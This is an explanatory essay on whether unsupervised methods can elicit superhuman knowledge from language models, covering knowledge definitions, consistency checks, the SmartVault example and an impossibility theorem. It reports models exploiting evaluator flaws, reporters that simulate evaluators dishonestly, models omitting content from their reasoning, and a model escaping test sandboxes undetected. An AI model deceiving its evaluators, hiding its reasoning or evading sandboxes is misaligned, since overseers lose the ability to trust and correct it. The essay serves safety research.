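# Testing whether unsupervised methods can draw superhuman knowledge out of AI models

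## What superhuman knowledge in a model is, and what a test of it must show

Unsupervised elicitation is a family of methods for getting a language model to report what it knows about a task without using any human answers to that task. Researchers study it because they expect AI models to learn things that people cannot check, and the usual way of training models depends on people checking their work. The methods are hard to test for the same reason: a researcher needs the correct answer to tell whether a method has recovered a piece of knowledge, and nobody has the correct answer when the knowledge is superhuman. Researchers therefore use test beds, which are sets of models, questions and known answers that resemble the real situation in some respects and differ from it in others.

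### How human supervision runs out

To build an assistant, developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Developers then train the model on demonstrations, which are responses that people wrote, and on judgements, in which people rate a response or pick the better of two. Each judgement is a label, meaning a tag on an example that marks which output counts as right.

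Human demonstrations and human feedback both become worse training data as the work gets harder. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe models copying the mistakes in demonstrations and learning to exploit flaws in feedback. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, cite earlier evidence that training on human ratings can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

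According to Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, supervision at the frontier of human knowledge can be noisy, because experts disagree even about questions they agree have an answer. It can be expensive, because it takes specialists or experiments. It can also be systematically wrong, which is the hardest problem to fix by spending more or adding raters. The post compares the model to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and learns to write what earns high marks, even when the student knows the answer is flawed. Let R be the reward that human evaluators give and R* the reward that a perfect evaluator would give. A model that can predict the difference between R and R* can raise its reward by giving answers that look right but are wrong. More capable models predict that difference better, so the problem grows as models become more capable.

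Unsupervised elicitation rests on the hope that this supervision is partly unnecessary. Wen and colleagues argue that a base model has already learned rich representations of concepts such as mathematical correctness and truthfulness from its training text, so it has little to learn about them from later training. Elicitation means getting a model to use or report knowledge it already has. Unsupervised methods use unlabelled examples of the task, with no reference answers (the answers that a test counts as correct) and no human judgements. Some have the model label many examples at once so that the labels are consistent with one another. Others train a probe, a small classifier, on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between receiving its input and producing its output.

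Superhuman knowledge here means knowledge that a model has and a stated group of people, with stated time and tools, lacks. Anyone claiming an example must show that the model knows it, say which people do not, and show that the person running the test can check it.

### Does the model know it?

Researchers do not agree on what it means for a language model to know something. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) calls the field's use of the word somewhat haphazard. One early and popular standard counts a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model may complete one wording correctly and fail on another with the same meaning. It is also unclear whether a model knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. In the paper's survey, philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions.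 *Beyond Questions* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating factual knowledge, acknowledges the lack of consensus and adopts a behavioural definition, in which knowledge is whatever shows in a model's output.

A behavioural reading of knowledge is awkward for elicitation, because a model may know more than it outputs. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition that allows for this. It starts with a question and a set of plausible answers, some correct and some not, and pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to a given way of using the model to score answers, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. With one correct answer and four wrong ones, a model that scores the correct answer above three of the four has a knowledge score of 0.75. A score of 1 on every phrasing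 of the question is perfect knowledge.

The scoring method distinguishes internal from external knowledge. An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to the words it might produce, while an internal score may also use its activations. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks answers better than every external score by a statistically significant margin.

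The researchers tested three openly available models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and book authors, and drew 1,000 answers per question from each model. The internal score, which came from a probe, measured more knowledge than any external score in all three models. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Google's Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the reference answer to the candidates by hand, and in 9% of the questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it.

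The probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions of the same four kinds, with correctness labels, while the external scores were not. The definition forbids training the probe on the facts under test, so it can't simply have memorised them. But it may still have learned something about what correct answers to such questions tend to look like, in which case part of the gap comes from the probe's training rather than the model's knowledge.

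### Elicitation and teaching

When a model's score rises after training, the training may have brought out an ability the model already had or given it a new one. This is an old worry in the study of probes, and it applies to any test that involves training. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) call bringing out an existing ability "eliciting" and adding a new one "teaching". They observe that both can start from identical scores and improve with more data, so comparing behaviour alone may not distinguish a latent ability from an absent one.

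They propose to tell them apart by counting how much information the model absorbs from the labels. Run through a set of n labelled examples in order. Before training on each one, note how surprising its label is to the model in its current state, measured in bits: a label that the model gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and a label it was sure of costs almost nothing. After training, measure the average cost L of the labels on fresh examples. Excess description length is then

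EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the cost of the i-th label just before the model trained on it. The sum is what the labels cost while the model was still learning. The subtracted term is what the same number of labels would cost the finished model. The difference is the predictive information that passed from the labels into the model.

Suppose two models both start by guessing on 1,000 true-or-false questions, at one bit per label, and both end at 0.1 bits. One stays at one bit for twenty examples and then drops immediately to 0.1, for an excess of 20 × 0.9 = 18 bits. The other improves evenly across all 1,000, for an excess of about 450 bits. Eighteen bits is far too little to specify how to do arithmetic, for example, but it may be enough to indicate that the examples are about arithmetic. The second model looks much more like one that had to learn the subject. Even a small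 excess needs careful interpretation, because Donoway and colleagues show that a model often gains quickly at the start merely by learning the format of the answers, which is separate from acquiring an ability. The calculation also requires correct labels, so it can diagnose what happened on a test bed but can't be used on questions whose answers nobody knows.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a starting score can mislead. The experiment used snapshots of OLMo, an openly released model, saved at different points in its training. Two snapshots each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. The initial test had missed some large difference between them. But because the model learned from the rewards which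 answers were right, the jump to 55% does not settle whether the better snapshot could already do the arithmetic or only learned it faster.

To remove that ambiguity, Mao and colleagues also trained with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are correct. Some snapshots still improved. In one run they replaced the maths questions with random strings and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem, and a snapshot that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no evaluation rose above 23%. It is hard to see how such training could have taught arithmetic, so this is fairly strong evidence that the snapshot already had the ability. However, the 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, and picking the best run requires reference answers. Average gains were smaller. When two snapshots trained on identical responses and identical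 random rewards, the later one gained an average of 4.5 or 13.7 percentage points, depending on which snapshot had written the responses, and the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9.

Unsupervised methods give the model no labels, so they cannot teach it the task in the most direct way. Their results still need this comparison, because researchers judge them against the same model trained with labels, and that model may have learned the task during that training.

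### Knowing, doing and saying

A model may also know an answer but fail to produce it. On some questions, for example, a probe picked out an answer that the model had not produced in a thousand attempts. Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, and most work on unsupervised elicitation deals with recognition. Wen and colleagues concentrate on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a given solution to a maths problem is correct, and leave open-ended text generation to a later round of reinforcement learning. A method that gets a model to judge a proof correctly does not necessarily enable it to write one.

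A model that is able to do a task may still be unwilling to try it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether models could break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of rounds. Of its attempts in the weakest sandbox, 45% succeeded without setting off an alarm. A tester who counted refusals as failures would have reported much lower ability.

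For questions of fact, the matching distinction is between truthfulness and honesty, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines formally. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable given the model's beliefs. A model whose beliefs are mistaken gives false answers when it is honest and can happen to give true ones when it is dishonest. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers are always true only under fairly demanding conditions, in which the model is capable enough and in a position to work the answer out. Elicitation aims at honesty, but tests almost always score truth, because the reference answers describe the world and nobody has a list of what the model believes. A low score may therefore mean that the method failed, or that it worked and the model was wrong.

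Asking a model a question and reading the reasoning it writes out before answering may not reveal what it believes. Training on human judgements favours answers that evaluators will believe, and where evaluators are mistaken, those answers differ from the ones the model would give if it reported its beliefs. Anthropic makes this point in its research recommendations: "Language models don't always say what they think."

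Written reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide to what a model knows. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In AISI's tests, according to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures on how often it happens without an instruction. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought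 monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of the trend to base models, which can work out more without writing it down as they get better at predicting text. These findings show that a model can do a good deal of thinking without writing it down, so if some piece of knowledge is missing from its written reasoning, that is poor evidence that the model lacks it. They do not show that models are concealing facts.

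### Which people do not know it?

Whether a model's knowledge is superhuman depends on which humans it is compared with. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that on many benchmarks, "superhuman" means only that a model beats average human accuracy. A model can do that on an organic chemistry exam without knowing anything a chemist doesn't.

Wen and colleagues use a task in which a model reads two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and identifies the man's. They call models strongly superhuman at this task. Five recruited annotators got 60% right on a sample of 100 test items, while the unsupervised method reached 80%. This shows an advantage over five annotators reading posts, but not over a linguist with statistical software and a week to spend, or over the same annotators if they could consult an AI model. A claim about superhuman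 knowledge is definite only if it specifies which people the model is compared with, how much time they have and what tools they can use.

Friedl and colleagues make the same relativity explicit by defining latent facts as facts hidden from whoever is asking. A model can know more than its questioner in two ways. It may have more information, as a person with a telescope has more than a person without, or it may draw better conclusions from the same information. Their example of the second is a drone that streams camera images and laser range measurements to a human operator. The operator receives all the data that the drone's AI receives, but the range measurements are a cloud of dots that a person cannot read, so the AI may have a much better idea of the shape and distance of the objects around the drone.

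*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the founding statement of the problem, has this second form. It describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show if people carry out some plan. Some plans would interfere with the cameras, so that everything looks fine on screen whatever has happened. If the model's predictions depend on its having worked out that the cameras will be tampered with, it "knows" something that the people watching the screen do not know and could not learn from more footage from the same cameras.

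### Can the tester check it?

The person who scores the test can know the answers even if the people being compared with the model don't. For the blog posts, the annotators had only the text, while the researchers had the gender that each author had reported. Nearly every usable test of superhuman knowledge requires an answer that is on record somewhere but unavailable to the people in the comparison. A side-by-side comparison is the easiest way to see how cases differ on all three questions.

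| Case | Does the model know it? | Who does not? | Can the tester check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common misconception | Often | Lay people answering from memory | Yes, from published sources |
| The gender of a blog's author | To a fair degree | Five annotators with only the text | Yes, from the authors' own reports |
| A planet inferred from another's orbit | It could, given the orbital data | Anyone who has not done the calculation | Only once someone finds it in the sky |
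| A true statement that no one can yet verify | Possibly | Everyone | No |
| One person's private taste | No, unless something reveals it | Everyone except that person | Yes, by asking |

TruthfulQA is a widely used benchmark of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. One question is which cities get less rain than Boston, which can be answered from a table of rainfall. A model that answers correctly has knowledge that most people lack, but experts and reference books have it too, and the model's training data may even have included the correction. Success on TruthfulQA is therefore some evidence that a method can get past popular errors, but little evidence that it can draw out knowledge absent from the written record.

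Neptune is closer to the real target. Astronomers inferred that the planet existed, and roughly where, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Friedl and colleagues use it as an example of a fact that stayed hidden from every observer until September 1846, when Johann Galle found the planet by telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Until then, a sceptic could have accepted every observation of Uranus and still doubted the conclusion. A test bed could copy this pattern by recording a model's answers now and scoring them when the evidence comes in. This requires waiting, and it works only for questions that someone eventually resolves.

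When nobody can verify a statement, the tester has no such date to wait for. Such statements are the reason people want elicitation methods. They are also the only row of the table for which no one can supply a reference answer, and the other rows are at best stand-ins for it.

When a question depends on the tester's private taste, the tester has the answer and the model has no knowledge to report. Wen and colleagues deliberately built such a task. They generated pairs of poems, labelled the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. Their method did no better than guessing. This result should not count against the method as a way of recovering knowledge, because the task description doesn't mention a preference for the sun, and that preference is unrelated to what the model has learned about good poetry. The result does show that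 an exact answer key is not enough to make a question a test of knowledge.

Contested claims of value raise a related difficulty. Canavan and colleagues mix solutions to school maths problems with political statements about how things ought to be. They want a method to give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores and political statements middling scores. They reason that people will use a method on some questions the model cannot answer decisively, and that a user who cannot check the answers needs to know which questions these are. A test with only questions that have clear answers cannot show whether a method's scores identify them.

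### Where reference answers enter

Researchers can use reference answers both to train a model or probe and to score its results. Unsupervised methods do without these answers in training, but researchers still use them in scoring. Canavan and colleagues score their methods on held-out questions with known answers, and add that such answers would not exist for real tasks beyond human ability.

What a test can show depends on where its scoring answers come from. Wen and colleagues distinguish golden labels, which they treat as correct, from human labels, which are the ordinary output of annotators. For the blog posts, the golden label is a record independent of the annotators. For their maths task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped to produce it by checking the steps of each solution against a worked answer. Alpaca is a set of paired assistant responses, and the task is to say which response in each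 pair is more helpful and harmless. Its golden label on the test items is the majority vote of four people, while the human labels used for training come from one person each. The unsupervised method beat training on these single annotations, which is a real result about noisy labels but cannot show superhuman judgement. If the model saw something about two responses that all four people missed, its answer would differ from theirs and the test would mark it wrong.

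If people supply the answer key, a test therefore can't detect knowledge beyond theirs, however capable the model is. A key taken from an independent record removes this limit, but only for questions the record covers. An unsupervised method would run on a question nobody can answer just as it does on a benchmark, but no one could score its output. To believe that output, we would have to rely on the method's results on other questions and have some reason to think those questions resemble this one.

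## Why recovery of superhuman knowledge is hard to measure

Good results on questions with known answers fall short of measuring whether a method recovers superhuman knowledge. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A tester needs reference answers to score how much knowledge a method has recovered.
2. If no person knows the answer to a question, no person can supply the reference answer.
3. Questions that do have reference answers differ from the target questions in ways that may matter.
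4. Success on questions that people can check does not establish success on questions that they cannot.

If all four are true, no test anyone can run today would prove that a method recovers superhuman knowledge. A good result can still make it more likely that the method works, and much of the disagreement is about how much more likely.

### Refuting a model without an answer key

A tester can sometimes show that a model is wrong without knowing the correct answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this into a general method. The tester chooses several inputs that are related in a way people can verify, and a rule that the true answers must obey because of that relation. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a team cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. A model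 that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage has made a mistake, although the tester cannot tell which figure is wrong.

Chess suits the method because engines play far better than people, and nobody can check whether their rating of a single position is right. The engine Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, Leela's rating changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After Black played that move, Leela put Black's chance of winning at zero.

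Such failures are rare, and giving the chess engine Leela eight times as much search reduced their number by a factor of 3 to 6.6. How many a tester finds also depends on how hard the tester looks. A genetic algorithm that evolved positions to make the engine contradict itself found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling did.

Fluri and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models of the time on forecasting questions. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

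| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sporting records and running totals move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In a third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but then granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. These decisions are clearly inconsistent, even if no one knows the correct bail decision.

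Consistency checks can therefore reveal errors without reference answers, but passing them doesn't show that a model's answers are true. If all of a forecaster's probabilities come from a single probability distribution, they satisfy every rule of probability, even if the distribution describes a world quite unlike ours. Properties other than truth can also satisfy consistency rules, so a method that searches for consistent labels may find one of those properties instead.

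In practice, more consistent models may also be more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured inconsistency as the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. For example, if a forecaster gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the same US presidential election, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins. They then compared inconsistency with accuracy on questions that had since been resolved, using the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome. For some consistency rules, such as those on conditional probabilities, the correlation across forecasters was above 0.9. For other rules, inconsistency was a poor guide to accuracy.

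Paleka and colleagues tried to exploit the correlation between consistency and accuracy by building a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules they had optimised for, but not on other rules, and its forecasts became no more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar on a smaller scale. When they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the first rule in the table fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Consistency is thus a poor test of any method that has already optimised for it, as some unsupervised methods do. The correlation was also measured on questions with known outcomes, so anyone who relies on it for other questions is assuming that those questions are similar.

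Peer prediction, a technique from crowdsourcing, also needs no answer key. It scores an answer by how well it helps to predict other respondents' answers, on the theory that truthful and informative answers reflect the world and therefore tell us something about what other people will answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the technique to language models and reports that it can rank them with only weak supervision, even when strong models try to deceive. Peer prediction seems likely to work poorly when models share an error, for example because they learned it from the same text, since a shared error also helps to predict the other models' answers.

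Without reference answers, a tester can prove that a model is wrong somewhere and can perhaps rank models against each other. But the tester still needs to know which answers are right to measure how much of a model's knowledge a method has recovered.

### Answers that arrive later or are easy to check

A question that nobody can answer today may be answerable later, as Neptune showed, and a forecast can be checked once its date arrives. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts that will resolve by 2028, so scores on these checks can eventually be compared with what happened.

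Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. Finding the prime factors of a very large number may be beyond any person, but anyone with a computer can check proposed factors by multiplying them. Such questions are the best objection to the second premise, because people can mark the model's answers without waiting, however capable the model is.

Some claims are much easier to check than others. An engineer can confirm a security flaw that a model has located in a program, but may have nothing comparable to inspect if the model's answer is that the program has no flaw. Many questions that matter for safety are of the second type, because people want to know that nothing has gone wrong.

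People could use AI assistants to learn enough to judge harder answers. Christiano and colleagues take this possibility seriously but doubt that it will always be enough. A model learns whatever improves its predictions, while people learn by forming hypotheses and following explanations, and these two ways of learning may not reach the same knowledge equally efficiently. They suggest that a successor to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, might take far less compute to train than a system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does.

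Time settles some questions and others have a short proof, which reduces the number whose answers no one can check. Friedl and colleagues expect that some will always remain, since developers are unlikely ever to observe every fact they want to ask about. The questions that can be checked in these ways are also not a random sample, and a method may do better on them than on the rest.

### How checkable questions differ from the target

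Canavan and colleagues identify three ways the usual test sets are easier than the tasks people want elicitation for. First, they often contain no property more salient to the model than truth. The model represents a salient property strongly, so an unsupervised method tends to find it first. Second, about half the examples are true and half false, whereas real programs being screened for malicious code will be almost all harmless. Third, every example has a definite answer, whereas real datasets also contain vague questions. When the researchers built datasets without these simplifications, no method they tried was reliable on any of them.

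A test can differ from its target and still be informative. Drug trials, for example, inform the treatment of patients who were not in them. A difference matters only if the method's success depends on it. Researchers can check this for salience, balance and vagueness by varying one at a time while keeping the answer key. They cannot do the same for the defining feature of the target questions, that nobody has the answer, because they would have no way to score the result. Whether that feature should affect a method is therefore a theoretical question, and the clearest reason to think it could comes from a thought experiment.

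### The guarded vault

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system contains a prediction model, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch predicted footage and judge whether it looks good. The system then searches many possible sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

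People cannot follow the more complicated sequences, so they judge them only by the footage. If a sequence lets a thief replace the diamond with a perfect fake, or makes the camera show a false picture, the footage still looks excellent, and the search may choose that sequence. Adding cameras makes this harder because a sequence must fool more of them, but a capable enough search might still find one that does.

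The developers try to extract the prediction model's knowledge of such tampering by adding a reporter, a second output that shares the model's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on situations that people fully understand, in which a much weaker AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer correctly when the plans are too complicated for people to follow. This approach relies on easy-to-hard generalization, in which a model trained on easy questions with reliable answers also does well on hard ones.

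Two quite different reporters could result. To describe them, the report assumes that the prediction model and the human each represent the world as a Bayes net, a network in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it.

The honest reporter, which the report calls the direct translator, converts the prediction model's variables into the human's. Suppose the model tracks what is at every point in space, while the owner thinks in terms of places such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The honest reporter finds the point where the model places the diamond and names the place that contains that point.

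The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. It gives that conclusion as its answer, regardless of what the prediction model has computed about the diamond.

Four cases show where their answers to the question about the pedestal agree and where they differ.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Evaluator's answer | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
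|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a picture that later slips | The picture, then an empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

For any situation x, let t(x) be the true answer, which we assume the model knows, and h(x) the answer the evaluator would give. The honest reporter answers t(x) and the human simulator answers h(x). Wherever the evaluator is right, h(x) = t(x), so the two reporters agree. If the evaluator is right about every training example, both reporters get the same training score, and the score gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

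The evaluator's mistakes make this problem worse. Suppose the evaluator labels 1,000 examples and gets 20 wrong. The human simulator agrees with all 1,000 labels. The honest reporter agrees with 980 and looks less accurate, so training favors the simulator.

The vault example supports the fourth premise because it describes a system that correctly answers every question people can check but fails on one they can't, even though it has the knowledge to answer both. The example shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case, and they reject a training strategy if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails. Christiano still gave perhaps a 50% chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case.

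### An impossibility theorem

In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues turned part of this argument into a theorem. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows between variables show what influences what. Circles stand for features of the world, squares for decisions, and diamonds for utility, the score that training tries to maximise. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the decision-maker has access to that variable's value.

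The main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives a question about the weather and a report that gives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. In a diagram of this setup, each measurement and the question is a circle with an arrow into a square, which represents the reporter's answer. The developers have the same report, so if they ask about the temperature, they can compare the answer with the measurement and score it 1 or 0.

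Sunshine is different because the report contains no measurement of it. It influences the other measurements, so there are arrows from sunshine to them, and the reporter may be able to infer whether the sun was out. But there is no arrow from sunshine to the score, because the developers did not observe sunshine and so the feedback cannot depend on it directly.

The diagram also represents changes in circumstances. For example, using reports from a hotter country changes the probability distribution for temperature, and a wind gauge that jams and always shows no wind changes how the wind measurement depends on the wind. A system is robustly capable on a set of such circumstances if its answers earn the highest possible expected score in each of them.

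For the theorem, the diagram includes an evaluator, who makes a best guess at the right answer and scores the system 1 if its answer matches and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues first consider an evaluator who makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict. Every robustly capable system then gives the evaluator's answer even where it believes something else, because the honest answer would score lower. This need not happen if the system can't predict the mistakes, since answering honestly may then score best.

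The impossibility theorem itself covers a perfect evaluator. It makes four assumptions:

- The training score rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training circumstances.
- The evaluator makes a mistake in some circumstance outside training.
- The training strategy is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them.

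Under these assumptions, training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

The proof compares two goals. One rewards the answer most likely to be true given the system's information, and the other rewards the answer the evaluator would give. These answers are the same in every training circumstance, so the same behaviour is optimal for both goals. A system that pursues agreement with the evaluator everywhere, with complete competence, therefore has a perfect training record, and an indifferent training strategy may produce it. In the circumstance where the evaluator is mistaken, this system gives the evaluator's wrong answer, although its own picture of the world may be accurate. The vault example shows the same failure, but the proof requires no assumptions about how the model or the person thinks.

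The theorem assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them. Christiano and colleagues regard the lack of such a shared vocabulary as a central part of the problem, so the real situation may be harder. The result about predictable mistakes also assumes that the system's answers do not influence the events it is asked about. Finally, the theorem shows only that training is not certain to produce an honest system, so training could still produce one 99 times out of 100.

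The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. The paper's abstract omits this assumption and states that no feedback strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. Such feedback does give both systems the same score, but a training algorithm may still find one of them more easily than the other. If developers knew that it favoured the honest one, the theorem would not apply. The theorem is best read as showing that, besides a perfect training record, developers need a reason to think that their method favours honesty.

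### From training to testing

Friedl and colleagues prove a result about training, and extending it to tests is a short inference. If two systems give the same answer to every question on a test, any score computed from those answers will be the same for both. An honest reporter and a human simulator give the same answers wherever the simulated person is right, so a test made up only of such questions, however long, cannot distinguish them.

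A tester who knows more than the simulated person can do better. Christiano and colleagues suggest having one person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer will give wrong answers, and the operator can detect the errors.

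A reporter that reasons as well as any person could, including about weakness number 9, passes the operator's test but still fails when an attack depends on physics that no person understands. This suggests that, in general, an answer key from a better-informed source can expose a model that simulates less-informed people, but not one that simulates somebody as well informed as the source. In the blog-post task, for example, the unsupervised method beat the five annotators, so it was not just reproducing their judgement, but it may have been reproducing what a more skilled reader would conclude.

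Unsupervised methods are in a somewhat better position than the vault's reporter. No evaluator scores their answers during training, so an evaluator's mistakes can't cause training to reward simulation, and the theorem does not apply to them directly. But a base model learns to predict text that people wrote, which requires some representation of what people believe. Canavan and colleagues include human beliefs among the properties that may be more salient to a model than truth. A method that looks for whatever property best organises the examples could find what people think instead of what is true, and it would still score perfectly on questions that people answer correctly.

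### Does training favour honesty?

The strongest reply to the last two premises is that models may generalize honestly even though nothing in their training record guarantees it. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight. The prediction model has already computed where the diamond is, and reporting that may be the most natural way to answer. A human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, whereas an honest reporter only needs a mapping between a few human concepts and the model's own. If training favors simple solutions, the honest reporter should have an advantage.

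That advantage may shrink as models improve. How people think stays the same, so a human simulator doesn't get more complex, but translation does as the model's way of representing the world moves further from ours. A model that represents a room as rigid objects can easily count the people in it, but one that represents it as atoms or fields needs a much longer definition of "person". At some point, imitating people could become simpler than translating.

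Penalising slow answers might also favour honesty, because the simulator must work out what a person would conclude, while the honest reporter can look up something the prediction model has already computed. Christiano and colleagues reply that imitating human reasoning about the training examples may take little computation, while looking things up in an enormous model may take a lot. They consider this reply weaker than the one about simplicity, and leave open the possibility that well-chosen, difficult examples would give the honest reporter a lasting advantage.

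Experiments give some reason for optimism. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that neural networks learn simpler functions first, and that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels correct some of its errors. The paper adds that models tend to keep errors that follow a simple pattern, such as agreeing with the user, because learning the pattern improves the training score. The same distinction between predictable and unpredictable mistakes matters in the theorem.

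Harris and colleagues tried to influence how a model generalizes by telling it, in each training example, what kind of evaluator was judging it. In one experiment, they trained a small Llama model on progressive and conservative political writing, with each piece labelled by its slant. They asked the trained model for writing under the label "unbiased", a label not used in training. An automated judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the drop.

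The second experiment more closely resembles the vault example. A small Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and the reward partly favoured agreeing with wrong answers. A label stated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, the label described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, stricter than any in training. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% without labels. Six of the nine training runs learned to follow the label, and three did not.

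These results show that a model can generalize from flawed evaluators to a better one, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic expectations. But the researchers could tell that it had worked only because they could check the addition themselves. A model that had learned to imitate a stricter person, rather than to report what it believed, would have done equally well. Researchers could repeat such experiments with many kinds of evaluator and many gaps between what the evaluator knows and what the model knows. Consistent success would make honest generalization more credible, but applying it to questions that no person can answer would still be an extrapolation.

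### Looking inside the model

The theorem covers only feedback based on behaviour, so the other option is to also use information about how the model computes its answers. An honest reporter and a human simulator may give the same answers in training, but they compute them differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to provide another kind of feedback.

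In the simplest case, a single artificial neuron would be active when the model expects the diamond to be in the vault. Researchers could read that neuron directly and ignore the reporter. They would need to check that it did not represent "a person would think that the diamond is in the vault" instead. Christiano and colleagues suggest that its connections to other neurons might show which of the two it represents. They worry more about cases in which a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's activations. The more complicated the function, the easier it is for researchers to construct the concept they were looking for rather than discover it in the model.

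The order of the computation might also help distinguish the simulator from the honest reporter. The honest reporter can answer as soon as the prediction model has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The simulator seems to need the finished footage, so one could penalise reporters that depend on that footage. But this penalty could fail if the thief first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Before computing whether the theft takes place, the model can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe. A dishonest reporter could use this to answer without the finished footage.

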